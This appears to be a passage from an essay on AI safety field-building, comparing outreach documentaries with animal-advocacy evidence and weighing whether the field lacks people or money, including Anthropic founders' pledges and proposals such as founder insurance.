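The surveys and the trials could both be right. If one viewer in 5,000 goes vegan because of a film, a trial that shows it to 500 people will probably not include any of them. So few converts hardly affect how much meat a country eats, so the trials measure what matters most to animal campaigners. For a recruiter, though, one in 5,000 would be an excellent result. The trials therefore don't rule out recruiting researchers through videos, but they are a good reason not to count newsletter sign-ups, or promises to look into AI safety careers, as recruits.

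Changes in attitude can fade as well. One study followed 594 first-year students whose university had assigned them *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a book about where food comes from. Their views on meat, organic food and large companies shifted considerably, but most of these shifts had disappeared a year later.

Some documentaries achieve a great deal through consumer pressure instead. *Blackfish* (2013) was about the captive orcas at SeaWorld. A study based on stock-market data and 26 interviews concluded that the film reduced attendance and the company's value, and that the financial trouble led SeaWorld to stop breeding orcas. Viewers only had to stay away from a theme park, and campaigners had one company to pressure. This is closer to a political campaign about AI than to recruitment.

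Outreach about farmed animals can also raise money quickly. In 2025 an episode of the Dwarkesh podcast raised over $2 million for FarmKind, which collects donations for charities that help farmed animals. The podcast usually covers AI, so many of its listeners had probably already heard a lot about AI risk. They could help farmed animals immediately by funding other people's work, but most of them would have found it much harder to get an AI safety job.

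Animal Charity Evaluators rates documentaries as moderately promising but found no cost-effectiveness estimates for books, documentaries or podcasts about animals. The closest was a Rethink Priorities estimate that a short video of farmed pigs cost $150 per pig saved, with a range of $23 to $560. Animal Charity Evaluators thought that was poor value, and the underlying experiment had problems. But the estimate gives the cost of an outcome donors want, unlike the figure of 11 cents per engagement hour.

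### Whether AI safety needs people or money

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that AI safety lacks certain kinds of people more than it lacks money. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion this year and says staff time is its main limit. Kairos and Constellation say employers can't fill jobs for generalists. All three are recruiting, so they have a reason to emphasise the shortage, but Coefficient Giving would be unlikely to name staff time as its main limit if it were running out of money.

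A field can have plenty of money while some of its organisations are short of it. Coefficient Giving supplies a large share of the total, and a group whose strategy it dislikes may struggle to pay its rent. Donors who disagree with Coefficient Giving can therefore achieve more than the overall figures suggest. A typical supporter who agrees with it probably adds less by giving $500 to the organisations it funds than they would have a few years ago.

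Much more money may be coming. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated at the time that each had about $3.7 billion, which made the pledges worth about $21 billion in total. When the company's shares began trading, the pledges were worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, a stake worth about $75 billion at its opening valuation of $1.5 trillion.

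Other employees will have money to give too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. According to KSL, many employees will become millionaires, but many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. If the co-founders gave away their $112 billion over ten years and 1% went to the field, it would receive $112 million a year, about a third of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. At 10%, it would receive $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope to get some of the money. The value of the pledges rose more than fivefold in less than a year, and it could fall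 as quickly. The historian Benjamin Soskis also told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The LessWrong reader who expected this money to make good people and projects scarce thought it important to start building capacity as soon as possible, because capacity-building takes time to set up and produce results, and some kinds of it snowball. This seems right for jobs that depend on experience. There are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world, so an extra $1.1 billion a year would give each of them another $18 million to $37 million to grant. Someone like Priya would be even more valuable then than she is now, and it would help if she had already spent two years learning the field.

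Money can also attract some of the people the field lacks. Another reader thought that fear of ending up without a career stops able people from starting organisations that bring in others. The reader proposed that a funder insure selected founders by promising them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they fail and can't find a decent job. Each failure would cost the funder at most $120,000 to $300,000, and the reader expected most founders to find work within a few months. Higher salaries could also attract security engineers. Neither measure would quickly produce more researchers who are good at supervising beginners, and generous funding would also attract people who mainly want the money.

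Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". GiveWell took years to reach its present size, even in a field where researchers can count deaths and run trials. AI safety grantmakers would have to grow just as much with far less evidence about which grants work.

An appeal for small donations therefore makes less sense at the end of most videos about AI than at the end of a film about malaria. The exceptions are appeals for groups that large donors won't support or that have a reason to refuse large donors' money. An organisation that tests Anthropic's models, for example, might not want to depend on people who own Anthropic shares. A thousand people giving $500 a year would pay for perhaps three of its staff.
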